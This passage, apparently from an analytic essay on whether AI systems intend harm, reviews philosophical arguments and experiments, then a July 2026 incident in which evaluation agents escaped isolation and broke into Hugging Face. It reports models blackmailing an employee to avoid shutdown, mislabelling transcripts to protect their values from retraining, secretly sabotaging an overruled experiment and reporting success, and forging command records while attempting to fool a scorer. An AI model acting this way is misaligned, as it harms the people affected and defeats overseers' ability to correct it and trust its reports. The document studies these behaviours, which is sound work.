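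The second premise looks weaker. A network starts with a single code for "bat", but its later layers combine each word with the words around it, so its internal state for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The "rabbit" feature that Anthropic found in Claude seems to be an internal representation connected to behaviour, which is what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for, though they could reply that it represents the word and not the animal. Grzankowski and colleagues object more generally to claims that a model's training rules out understanding. A model may learn to represent what speakers have in mind because this helps it predict what they say, and a sceptic has to show that it hasn't, which is hard.

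Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that if people used English words in the same patterns but with quite different meanings, a model would learn the same weights. That is plausible for a model that learns only from text, but it fails for an agent that learns from what its commands do. If the command for deleting files copied them instead, the agent would see different results and learn something else. Even if the argument succeeds, it is about meaning something by words. A fox can't do that, but it can still dig under a fence to get at the hens.

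### The consciousness requirement

Some people have a simpler reason to doubt that machines intend anything. They think that an agent can intend something only if it is aware of what it is trying to do, and that machines are not aware of anything. Keshet comes close to this view when he requires that a state be meaningful for the subject itself, and he finds no evidence that language models have a first-person perspective.

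The first premise is too strong. A driver deep in conversation brakes for a red light on purpose and may not remember doing so a minute later. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, although sceptics themselves, rely on intentions that speakers often can't put into words, and they cite evidence that many abilities survive damage to explicit memory. Defenders can weaken the premise to say that an unnoticed intention must belong to a creature that is conscious at other times. But then they need to explain why that makes the driver's unnoticed state an intention, when a state that does the same job in a machine is not one.

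Nobody knows how to establish the second premise. Some theorists think consciousness requires a body, which language models lack. Grzankowski and colleagues describe this as an open dispute, though they doubt that current models are conscious. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences will produce such descriptions whether or not it has experiences, so here the debunking explanation does compete with the mental one.

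Grzankowski and colleagues respond by distinguishing demanding mental states, such as consciousness and moral agency, from undemanding ones, such as belief and desire. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, a desire is an internal state that has a certain content and plays the causal role people normally attribute to desires. Grzankowski and colleagues claim that this account describes a real kind of mental state, though not necessarily human desire, which may involve more. They also claim that people can say a model has this kind of state as long as they make clear which kind they mean. Accident definitions don't specify whether an intention of this less demanding kind is enough to make an event "intended".

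Psychologists have found a similar division in how people judge other minds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that these judgements often fall along two dimensions, agency (planning and self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure and hunger). A person can credit something with agency without also crediting it with experience.

If intent required consciousness, an accident investigator could not use logs or reruns to determine whether an AI system intended harm, because neither would show whether the system was conscious. The requirement would therefore be useless to the investigator, though it could still be true.

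### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing a chatbot as a performer, which continues a conversation the way a character who fits it would. They argued that producing a character's words is not the same as having the character's aims, and that the underlying model has no agenda of its own either, since "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, the character may appear to want something, but nothing does. Stories about an AI that attacks people to protect itself are common, so a suitable prompt will lead a chatbot to play that AI. Shanahan and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened a user with blackmail in February 2023.

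Shanahan and colleagues also suggest an experiment in which someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then plays twenty questions with it. When the chatbot finally names the object, the player has it generate that answer again. Sometimes it will name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. They think the chatbot likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows the range as it goes. On Bratman's account this is a failure of commitment, and so a reason to deny that the chatbot intends anything. But they note that a chatbot that records its object in a hidden monologue avoids the problem. Many agents now keep such notes.

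A human actor who plays a poisoner doesn't intend to kill anyone. His own aim is to give a performance, and he makes sure the glass holds only water. If he knowingly uses real poison, being in character is no defense. On the role-play reading, there is no such actor. If nothing behind the character has an aim, no harmless purpose explains what the system did, and only the character's aims are left to explain it. Frankish does put an aim behind the character, which is to play the chat game well, but then the system does intend something.

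Shanahan and colleagues see part of this difficulty. They say that a chatbot acts but does not act "for itself", then concede that once its role-play has real effects, such as through email, the distinction between pretending to act for itself and actually doing so "starts to look a little moot". In the published version, as quoted by Glessmer (2025), they add that a chatbot playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person under severe threat. This claim is about danger, not intention, but it explains why they never offer role-play as reassurance.

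The competition test also helps here. "It is playing a character who wants the file" and "it wants the file" may describe the same behaviour at two levels, but they compete if they predict different things. An agent that is only playing a thief should stop stealing once the conversation no longer reads like a story about a thief, while an agent that wants the file should keep trying to get it.

### Every machine, or only these?

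Searle thought that machines can think. He held that brains are machines of a special kind, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could also have original intentionality. Protevi (2016), in notes for a philosophy course, summarizes this as the view that intentionality comes from the hardware, not the software. Shanahan has a different view of what is missing. On his web page *Large Language Models*, he writes that the limits of current models are not inherent, and that overcoming them would gradually make it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to them more literally.

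| Argument | Which machines it covers | What it denies them |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed aims (Searle) | Any computer, so far as its program goes | Aims and meanings of their own |
| Owned commitments (Keshet) | Systems that predict tokens and sample them, including those that also take images or sound | Responsibility, and also aims if they lack original intentionality |
| Words without a speaker (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Language models, with less force once they learn from the results of their actions | Meaning, and any aim beyond predicting tokens |
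| Consciousness | Any machine that is not conscious | Intention of every kind |
| Role-play (Shanahan and colleagues) | Raw language models and chatbots built on them | Aims behind the character |

Three of the five arguments don't apply to the game-playing agent that, by Ward and colleagues' test, intended to get the coin in CoinRun. They don't apply because the agent produces no text and plays no character. Someone who thinks it intended nothing has to rely on one of the other two, Searle's argument or the argument from consciousness.

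Shanahan and colleagues wrote about raw models, before any reinforcement learning, so their argument needs restating for today's products. Lin points out that later training changes the weights, which makes it harder to treat the assistant people talk to as a role played by an unchanged model.

### Purpose without blame

Keshet's conclusion could be right and still leave the accident question open. A three-year-old who pushes her brother off a chair to get the seat does it on purpose, even though she can't yet answer for her actions in the way Keshet's second condition requires. Nobody holds her morally responsible as they would an adult. But if she sets fire to the curtains because she wants to see them burn, the fire is not an accident.

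People can also be blamed for harm they didn't intend, as in Byrnes's case of the driver who closes his eyes on a dare. Definitions of an accident exclude events that somebody intended, whether or not anybody deserves blame for them. So even if nobody can blame a robot for a harm, it takes a further argument to show that the robot didn't cause it on purpose. In Keshet's paper, the only argument available is that models lack original intentionality, which is Searle's point again.

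Freire and colleagues take a middle position. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals and act with some independence, while people set its objectives and the conditions of its use. They attribute operational agency to such a system, but not human-like intentions or moral responsibility. Grzankowski and colleagues take a similar position. They are willing to attribute desires to language models, but they count moral agency among the states that call for more caution.

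### What scepticism does to the accident label

For a sceptic who denies that AI systems have purposes, a harm is an accident unless some person intended it, even on the any-agent reading. The burnt pallets are then an accident, and so is the dead alarm, even if the robot found the cable out of reach and went looking for the fuse box. If someone told the robot to burn the pallets, the fire was not an accident, because that person intended it. Leveson's definition sets no limit on causes, so it counts these losses as accidents whether or not AI systems can intend harm.

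There is a fair case for accepting this result. Suppose a rat gnaws through a signal cable and two trains collide. Even if the rat gnawed on purpose, the collision is an accident. When a tiger kills its keeper, people call it an attack, but an inspector may well record it as an accident at work. Formal classification seems to ignore any purposes animals have, so no one has to prove that they have none. The sceptic is also right that conduct can look purposeful when it isn't. Freire and colleagues cite the Heider-Simmel animation, in which people see pursuit, conflict and fear in a few moving shapes.

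The objection to this view is that it classes unlike events together as accidents. In one warehouse an alarm fails because a relay has corroded, and in another because a robot shut it off to keep it quiet. A second alarm on a separate circuit would probably solve the first problem, but the robot might disable that alarm too. And if a night worker cuts the power to finish his shift, and a robot next door does the same for the same apparent reason, only the robot's act counts as an accident. A sceptic can defend this difference only by saying that the label depends on something inside the worker that has no bearing on what either of them will do next.

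This objection is a strong reason not to use scepticism to sort accidents, but only a weak reason to reject it as a theory of mind. If Searle is right that programs don't give symbols meaning, awkward accident forms don't make him wrong. A sceptic can also answer the objection without conceding anything, by recording whether the system was goal-directed, meaning that it pursued the same outcome by other means when blocked. The robot's alarm and the corroded relay then go on separate lines of the form, neither of which mentions intention.

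## What experiments show about a model's reasons for harmful acts

An AI model that causes harm may be acting for a reason, but it may also be making a mistake, repeating a response that training rewarded, or copying the kind of story in which an AI turns on people. These explanations predict different behaviour when an experimenter changes what the model stands to gain or makes the situation less like a story.

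### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment", the best-known test of whether models do harm under pressure, had language models work as agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that it faced shutdown and that an employee called Kyle was having an affair, which it could threaten to expose. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). Models also did harm in scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder, according to Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*.

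Results on newer models vary widely. *TrustMI* (2026) reports results from the blackmail scenario for six open-weight models. Qwen 3.5 27B did harm in 76 per cent of runs. The other five never did, but there were so few runs that their true rate could be as high as 13 per cent. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's version.

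A rate of 96 per cent rules out a random slip, but it doesn't show what the model was trying to do, if anything. The scenario's designers had closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as they admit in the supplementary materials. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). This is a reason to want better controls, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

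### The chimpanzee comparison

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers lived with their animals, wrote down the most impressive signs and had no baseline for what chance would produce. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim. He found that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

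Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar faults in studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI to have. People repeat anecdotes without their context. GPT-4 became famous for lying to a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to block bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for it. Many studies also lack a control. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

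When a model has contradictory instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down, it may waver between them, and researchers then report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control that would also suit an accident investigator, which is to give the model the same kind of conflict about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers as much over the desserts, the shutdown result is only weak evidence of a wish to survive.

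The critics' last complaint is that some papers use loaded words. One paper reports that models "know" when they are being evaluated, though it showed only that they can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Another uses "pretending" and related words 137 times to describe a system that, in their view, has no single identity from which to pretend.

Some researchers reply that one vivid case is enough to show what a model could do at its worst. Summerfield and colleagues answer with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out, where only a pattern of such calls shows whether he is cheating or made a mistake. That seems right for any claim about intention. Their other main argument, that much apparent scheming is only instruction-following, matters less here. It concerns whose goal the model was pursuing, but an agent that blackmails someone to reach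 a goal in its instructions still intends the blackmail, just as a hired arsonist intends the fire.

### Taking the threat away

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added some of the missing controls. It used 35 scenarios set in ordinary office work, from hospitals to law firms. Each contained a threat to the agent, such as a planned shutdown or the loss of its tools, and an opportunity to respond harmfully. The agent came across both while doing routine tasks, without the deadlines that pressured models in the 2025 study. The study ran each model 25 times per scenario, then repeated the tests without the threat, without the opportunity, and without either. The table gives the percentage of runs with harmful conduct for four of the ten models.

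| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The last column is the neutral control, and it makes simple error an unlikely explanation, since models that merely blundered would blunder there too. The "opportunity only" column bears on intention because removing the shutdown threat amounts to guaranteeing that the agent keeps running, which is close to what Ward and colleagues' causal test requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misconduct rate fell by nearly half without the threat, so some of its misconduct depended on it. Grok 4.20's rate hardly fell and GPT-5.4 mini's rose slightly, so self-defence does not explain most of those two models' misconduct. They may have had some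 other aim, or they may simply misbehave when they have the opportunity.

The figures are somewhat noisy because another model, GPT-5 mini, scored the responses. Its scores agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 105, but it sometimes labeled neutral phrases as malicious. Removing a threat also changes the story, so even a model that was copying thrillers might behave better without the threat.

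### Changing only the consequence

Lynch and colleagues ran a test that is harder to explain as copying. They asked models to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed an operator's order in each of 18 transcripts. It had refused every order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, they told the judges that the company would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to behave this way. In a second version, the company would instead use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this training. In a third, they left this information out.

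Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of 90 calls under the first version, 16.7 per cent under the second and 27.8 per cent under the third. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the rate from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The transcripts and the right answer were the same throughout, so misreading the transcripts can't explain the difference. The judges seem to have given most of the wrong labels to protect the refusals from training, and some said so in their written reasoning. They could also have declined. When the prompt explicitly offered that option, most Claude judges declined most of the time, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7 per cent of calls.

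Some of the errors may have come from ambiguity in the word "compliant", which some judges may have taken to mean compliance with Anthropic's own rules. A stricter definition did cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7 per cent, and in most of the other calls the model returned no valid label, usually because it refused to. But ambiguity alone would not make the label depend on what the company does with it. People also tend to interpret an ambiguous rule in favour of the result they want, and that result is then part of their reason.

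This is the best evidence here that a model did something wrong for the sake of an outcome. If those labels had corrupted a real training set, an investigator using the any-agent reading would have good grounds to deny that it was an accident. But the result doesn't generalise far. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and most of the models they report on from other companies mislabelled between 1 and 14 per cent.

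### Choosing a way that would work

The same researchers also found a case that looks like planning. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, and the project lead overruled it. The model reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it. It instead planted a file of zeros where the job would load its settings, so that the run would finish normally but do nothing. It then reported a success, and admitted the change only when the lead asked pointed questions.

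Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11, and its methods included editing configuration files and rewriting production code. That is goal-directed behaviour, and rejecting a method because it would fail is what Bratman expects of a planner. But Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would produce this result and refined it partly against Gemini. In 12 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the work secretly in 7 of those and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion seems to have made little difference, though the numbers are small. A useful further control would be a run in which the lead has already cancelled the experiment.

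It can be hard to establish whether a model understood the harm. In another simulation, a company founder asked GPT-5.5 to tidy a spreadsheet, which meant removing a $35,000 payment to himself before investors could ask about it. GPT-5.5 removed it and never wrote that this looked like fraud. In a related run, it saw that the founder's figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. So it could recognise the problem, but that doesn't prove it did in the first run. If it did, and was almost certain that investors would lose money, it obliquely intended their loss; otherwise, its part in the loss was an error.

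### Copying a story

The argument that models do harm by imitating what they have read comes mostly from Anthropic itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models blackmailed people. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when the models acted as agents, they fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text. In this account, the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

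Two findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't change what sabotage would achieve, so a purpose doesn't explain the difference, but the model may have treated the scenario as a story about another AI. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on invented stories of AIs behaving well, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

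This is good evidence about where the behaviour came from, but a model can still get an aim from a borrowed script. A boy who learns from films how to steal cars intends to steal the cars he takes. It would count against intention if a model followed the script even where it no longer made sense, for instance by blackmailing Kyle after he had lost any power over the shutdown.

Anthropic's fixes also show that a good score on one test can prove little. Training on scenarios much like the blackmail test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on it close to zero, but the model still misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets a perfect score on blackmail but mislabelled 82.2 per cent of transcripts in Lynch and colleagues' first condition.

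### Reasons on the page

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the reason a model gives for blackmailing somebody may not be the one that mattered. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four open models in the blackmail scenario. The study took 20 pieces of reasoning from each model that had ended in blackmail, cut the text at a given sentence, and had the model continue from there 100 times. If removing a sentence leaves the share of runs ending in blackmail unchanged, that sentence had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

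Removing a sentence about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed Kyle, even though the model rarely wrote anything similar afterward. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. In Davidson's terms, survival looks like a reason the models stated but did not act on. But removing a sentence doesn't remove whatever state inside the model produced it, so a desire to keep running could still influence the model without appearing in what it writes.

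Other studies show that models leave out of their reasoning things that influenced their answers. In a common design, researchers slip a hint at the answer into a multiple-choice question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In a review of this work, Summerfield and colleagues say in one place that models mentioned the hint in 20 to 30 per cent of cases and in another that they did not mention it in 20 to 30 per cent, so the figure can't be relied on without checking the original studies.

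Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the model doesn't mention it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B questions with a hint that a professor favoured some wrong answer, and selected 40 cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted the reasoning, a sentence at a time, under the same question without the hint. The more of it they pasted, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The hint had slightly biased many steps in the reasoning, none of them obviously. The word "Wait", which often marks a model checking itself, appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted reasoning.

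So the written reasoning helps produce the answer, even when it omits something that swayed it. Investigators can use this reasoning, but they should also rerun the model from points within the text. Sentences that investigators write themselves are a poor substitute for the model's own. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that models largely ignored objections written by people, whereas objections the model had produced on a rerun could cut blackmail by as much as 100 per cent.

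Zhang and colleagues checked whether the reasoning of 2026 models showed awareness of the threat, the opportunity and the wrongness of the act, and whether it gave a justification. Gemini 3 Flash did harm in 54.6 per cent of runs but met all four conditions in only 30 per cent of its responses, so it did some of its harm without meeting all four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all four almost every time and did almost no harm. The absence of these elements from a model's reasoning is weak evidence that it did not intend harm, for the same reason that talk of survival is weak evidence that it did.

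### Looking inside

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes an experiment that bears directly on intention. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer as if Claude had written it, then asked about it. Claude said the word was an accident. When they also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into Claude's activity at an earlier point, Claude accepted the word as something it had meant to say.

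Claude therefore doesn't judge whether it meant a word only by rereading the text, which brings it a little closer to the self-knowledge that Anscombe asks for. But in the same experiment, Claude falsely claimed to have meant a word that the researchers had planted. The ability is also unreliable, since even the best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, identified an inserted concept only about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no inserted concept, the production models never reported one. So a report of an inserted concept is some evidence that there was one, but very little can be concluded from the lack of a report. None of these experiments involved a harmful act, or an aim that lasted longer than a few words.

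*TrustMI*, which studies how to control the trust that AI assistants place in their users, examines harm more directly. It varied the strength of an internal adjustment to the model during the blackmail scenario. With the prompt unchanged, Qwen 3.5 27B's rate of harm went from 8 per cent at one setting to 92 per cent at another. An internal state evidently affects whether this model does harm. But a state can make an act more likely without being the reason for it, just as being drunk can make someone more likely to start a fight without being the reason they fight. To show that the model acts for a purpose, researchers would have to identify a state that represents the outcome and show that changing the represented outcome changes the act.

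### Why cases are hard to label

All these methods need clear cases to check against, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that hardly any exist. The paper is about deception, but the difficulties apply to any harm that depends on what the model was trying to do.

Some deceptive behaviour has no purpose behind it. A stick insect, for example, fools birds just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it whines in the same way when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by changing what its target knows and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

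It may also be unclear whether the model takes the situation to be real. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether anyone has breached a secure site. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also narrated itself snapping to attention. When researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in this test, it often said an AI safety researcher. Its behavior looks more like writing fiction than trying to fool anyone.

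Prompts can also change what a model believes, so that a false statement is no longer a lie. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying it was Qwen and was very hard to convince otherwise. They think Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen.

There are partial replies. The paper grants that today's models mostly have to write out a complicated plan to carry it out, which makes their reasoning useful for now. Telling fiction from belief is also less of a problem in a test like the mislabelling one, which compares a model with itself in equally artificial conditions. Even if the model believed the test was an exercise, that alone would not explain why its answer changed with the consequence.

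### What a convincing test would contain

To test whether an agent blackmailed Kyle to avoid shutdown, researchers could first vary its goals, for example by giving it a task that the shutdown would not affect, or one that a scandal about Kyle would ruin. They could then let the agent learn, from the same inbox and at the same point, that the company had already cancelled the shutdown. If it still threatened Kyle, it was not doing so to stay running.

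They would also need a neutral control with the same structure but harmless content, like Summerfield and colleagues' example about desserts. Before each new experiment, they would write down how a model with the supposed aim should act in a situation it has not met. If Kyle hands the decision to a colleague, an agent that wants to keep running should leave him alone and focus on the colleague, while one that is acting out a blackmail story will probably go on threatening Kyle, because he is the one with the affair.

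The mislabelling experiment comes closest to this. It reversed the outcome in one condition and omitted it in another. To complete it, researchers could have the judges label transcripts about something nobody minds, such as a refusal to use bullet points, under the same threat of retraining. If Claude still mislabelled them, it would be reacting to talk of retraining rather than protecting something it valued. Researchers could then use the values each model seems to defend to predict which new transcripts it will mislabel, and test those predictions.

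## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, judged by each account

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, on some of its models. The test gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", which proves that the attack worked. The instructions allowed only that one flaw and warned that any other route would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Without being told to by any person, some found a way to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access to some systems and copied private data and code.

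Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted about 1,200 agents on the shared message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with some safeguards off.

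### Why the agents broke in

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back from submitting the flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it, and hoped Hugging Face held records that would help. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

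Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote down when they joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
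| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. Nobody checked these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might also show how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI's explanation is therefore more incomplete than wrong.

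The agents also knew that they were breaking the rules. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was outside the task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". This contradicts Fortune's (2026) early suggestion, in July, that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating.

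Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The impossibility of these tasks explains why the agents looked for another route, but it doesn't make the route they took unintended.

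### How far to trust the records

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. That bias is more likely to have hidden the attacking agents' awareness of wrongdoing than to have invented it. But Wijk and colleagues worry that the model exaggerated how well those agents coordinated, which would make them look more like planners than they were.

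The agents had falsified some of the records. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts show results for commands that the agents did not run as shown. Every forgery that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, though better forgeries would have been harder to find. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, but they did not try to disguise their reasoning, seemingly because they assumed the scorer would not read it. The reasoning is therefore unlikely to be staged, but it may be incomplete, because models often leave out things that influenced them.

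OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many others. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. The most serious gap for a study of intention is that they could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

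### Unintended by the companies

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". Its technical report calls the models' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of trying to solve the test, but also says that the group of agents "successfully completed its objectives". These statements are compatible if "unintended" refers to what people at OpenAI wanted and "objectives" to what the agents were trying to achieve. Wijk and colleagues are describing the agents' motive when they call the attack "primarily motivated by" learning about the scorer. The agents did get into Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues never saw them find a general way to fool the scorer.

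The title of Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, combines both points of view. An attack is normally intentional, so "accidental attack" makes sense only if the accident was OpenAI's and the attack was the agents'. Some people in AI safety have called the incident a warning shot, meaning a harmful event that reveals a larger danger, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

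On the operator reading, the intrusion was an accident. The strongest reason for doubt comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, after some fixes. Staff who knew all this may have been careless, but nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI was almost certain the agents would break into another company, so there was no oblique intent either.

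The result is the same if the operator is Hugging Face, because its staff did not intend the intrusion either. The intrusion is also an accident under Leveson's definition, because the owners neither planned nor wanted the loss. Whether the agents intended anything matters only on the any-agent reading.

### What the intentional stance predicts

Most of what the agents did makes sense if they wanted to pass the test and falsely believed that the scorer would check their methods. This would explain why they kept working after they could produce the flags, and why hundreds dropped other projects once someone had found a way into Hugging Face. Without the false belief, their behaviour is hard to explain, because an agent that wants marks and has the answers should hand them in.

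The rival explanation is that training had shaped the agents to probe whatever they could reach. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model, and that some of it had earned reward. This fits the agents that were simply exploring, and Wijk and colleagues say that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. But it doesn't explain why the agents cared so much about how the scorer worked. For the agents with no clear idea how the attack would help, the intentional stance supports a more modest claim, that they wanted to get into Hugging Face in case something useful was there, and that is enough to make the break-in intended.

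The agents also went in to read private data, so they intended to take it. But their behaviour fits poorly with a wish to hurt Hugging Face. One agent could have deleted or restarted the company's running machines and held back because of the ethical risk, though it continued the rest of the intrusion. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. The work the intrusion caused the company, such as locking the agents out and replacing stolen credentials, was of no use to the agents.

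The 700 agents were all taking the same test and reading each other's messages, so they are far from 700 separate trials. OpenAI later ran preliminary experiments on how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products, which encourage models to stay within bounds. The model evidently has no fixed wish to break into outside systems, but agents that did so without those instructions could still have acted on purpose.

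### Two natural checks on the causal test

The causal test depends on whether the agents would still have broken in if they had been sure of getting what they wanted anyway. Nobody ran that experiment, but something close to it happened twice.

A method for producing any flag was already on the board when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so getting the flags was probably not their reason. This is better evidence of their motives than anything they wrote about them, because it concerns what they did when they could already achieve one supposed goal. It isn't conclusive, because many agents avoided looking at their own flag for fear that the scorer would notice, and they may have wanted a worked solution that would look honest.

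The other check is whether the attack continued when it wasn't helping the agents. By 12 July the intrusion had turned up nothing useful for fooling the scorer, and the attack died down. If the agents had wanted access for its own sake, or to harm Hugging Face, this failure should not have mattered. So they seem to have broken in to fool the scorer.

But at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including several coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed them. Activity would have dropped after that whatever the agents wanted. Most of the board's other projects also slowed down on 12 and 13 July, which suggests that the loss of these agents explains much of the drop. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th.

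The same problem affects the best individual case. One agent, which had been assigning work to hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software under test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

A fairer comparison would follow only the agents that kept running, from when they learned the search had failed until the lockout, and measure whether they turned to other ways of fooling the scorer. Some of the effort on the board did return to OpenAI's own systems on the 13th, but by then Hugging Face was shutting the agents out. The proper experiment would put the scorer's code in each agent's folder from the start. Every agent would need a copy because some were searching on behalf of others, so an agent that had the code might still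 break in to help the rest.

Until someone does this, the causal test supports only a provisional conclusion. The agents probably intended the break-in and the taking of private data as means to learn about the scorer. They did not directly intend the clean-up work, since they would have had the same reason to attack if Hugging Face had been about to replace its credentials anyway. They intended it obliquely if they were almost certain that the attack would cause it. They may well have been, but the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote is mostly about rules and scope, and the agents never estimate the cost to the company in it.

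### Belief, desire and plan

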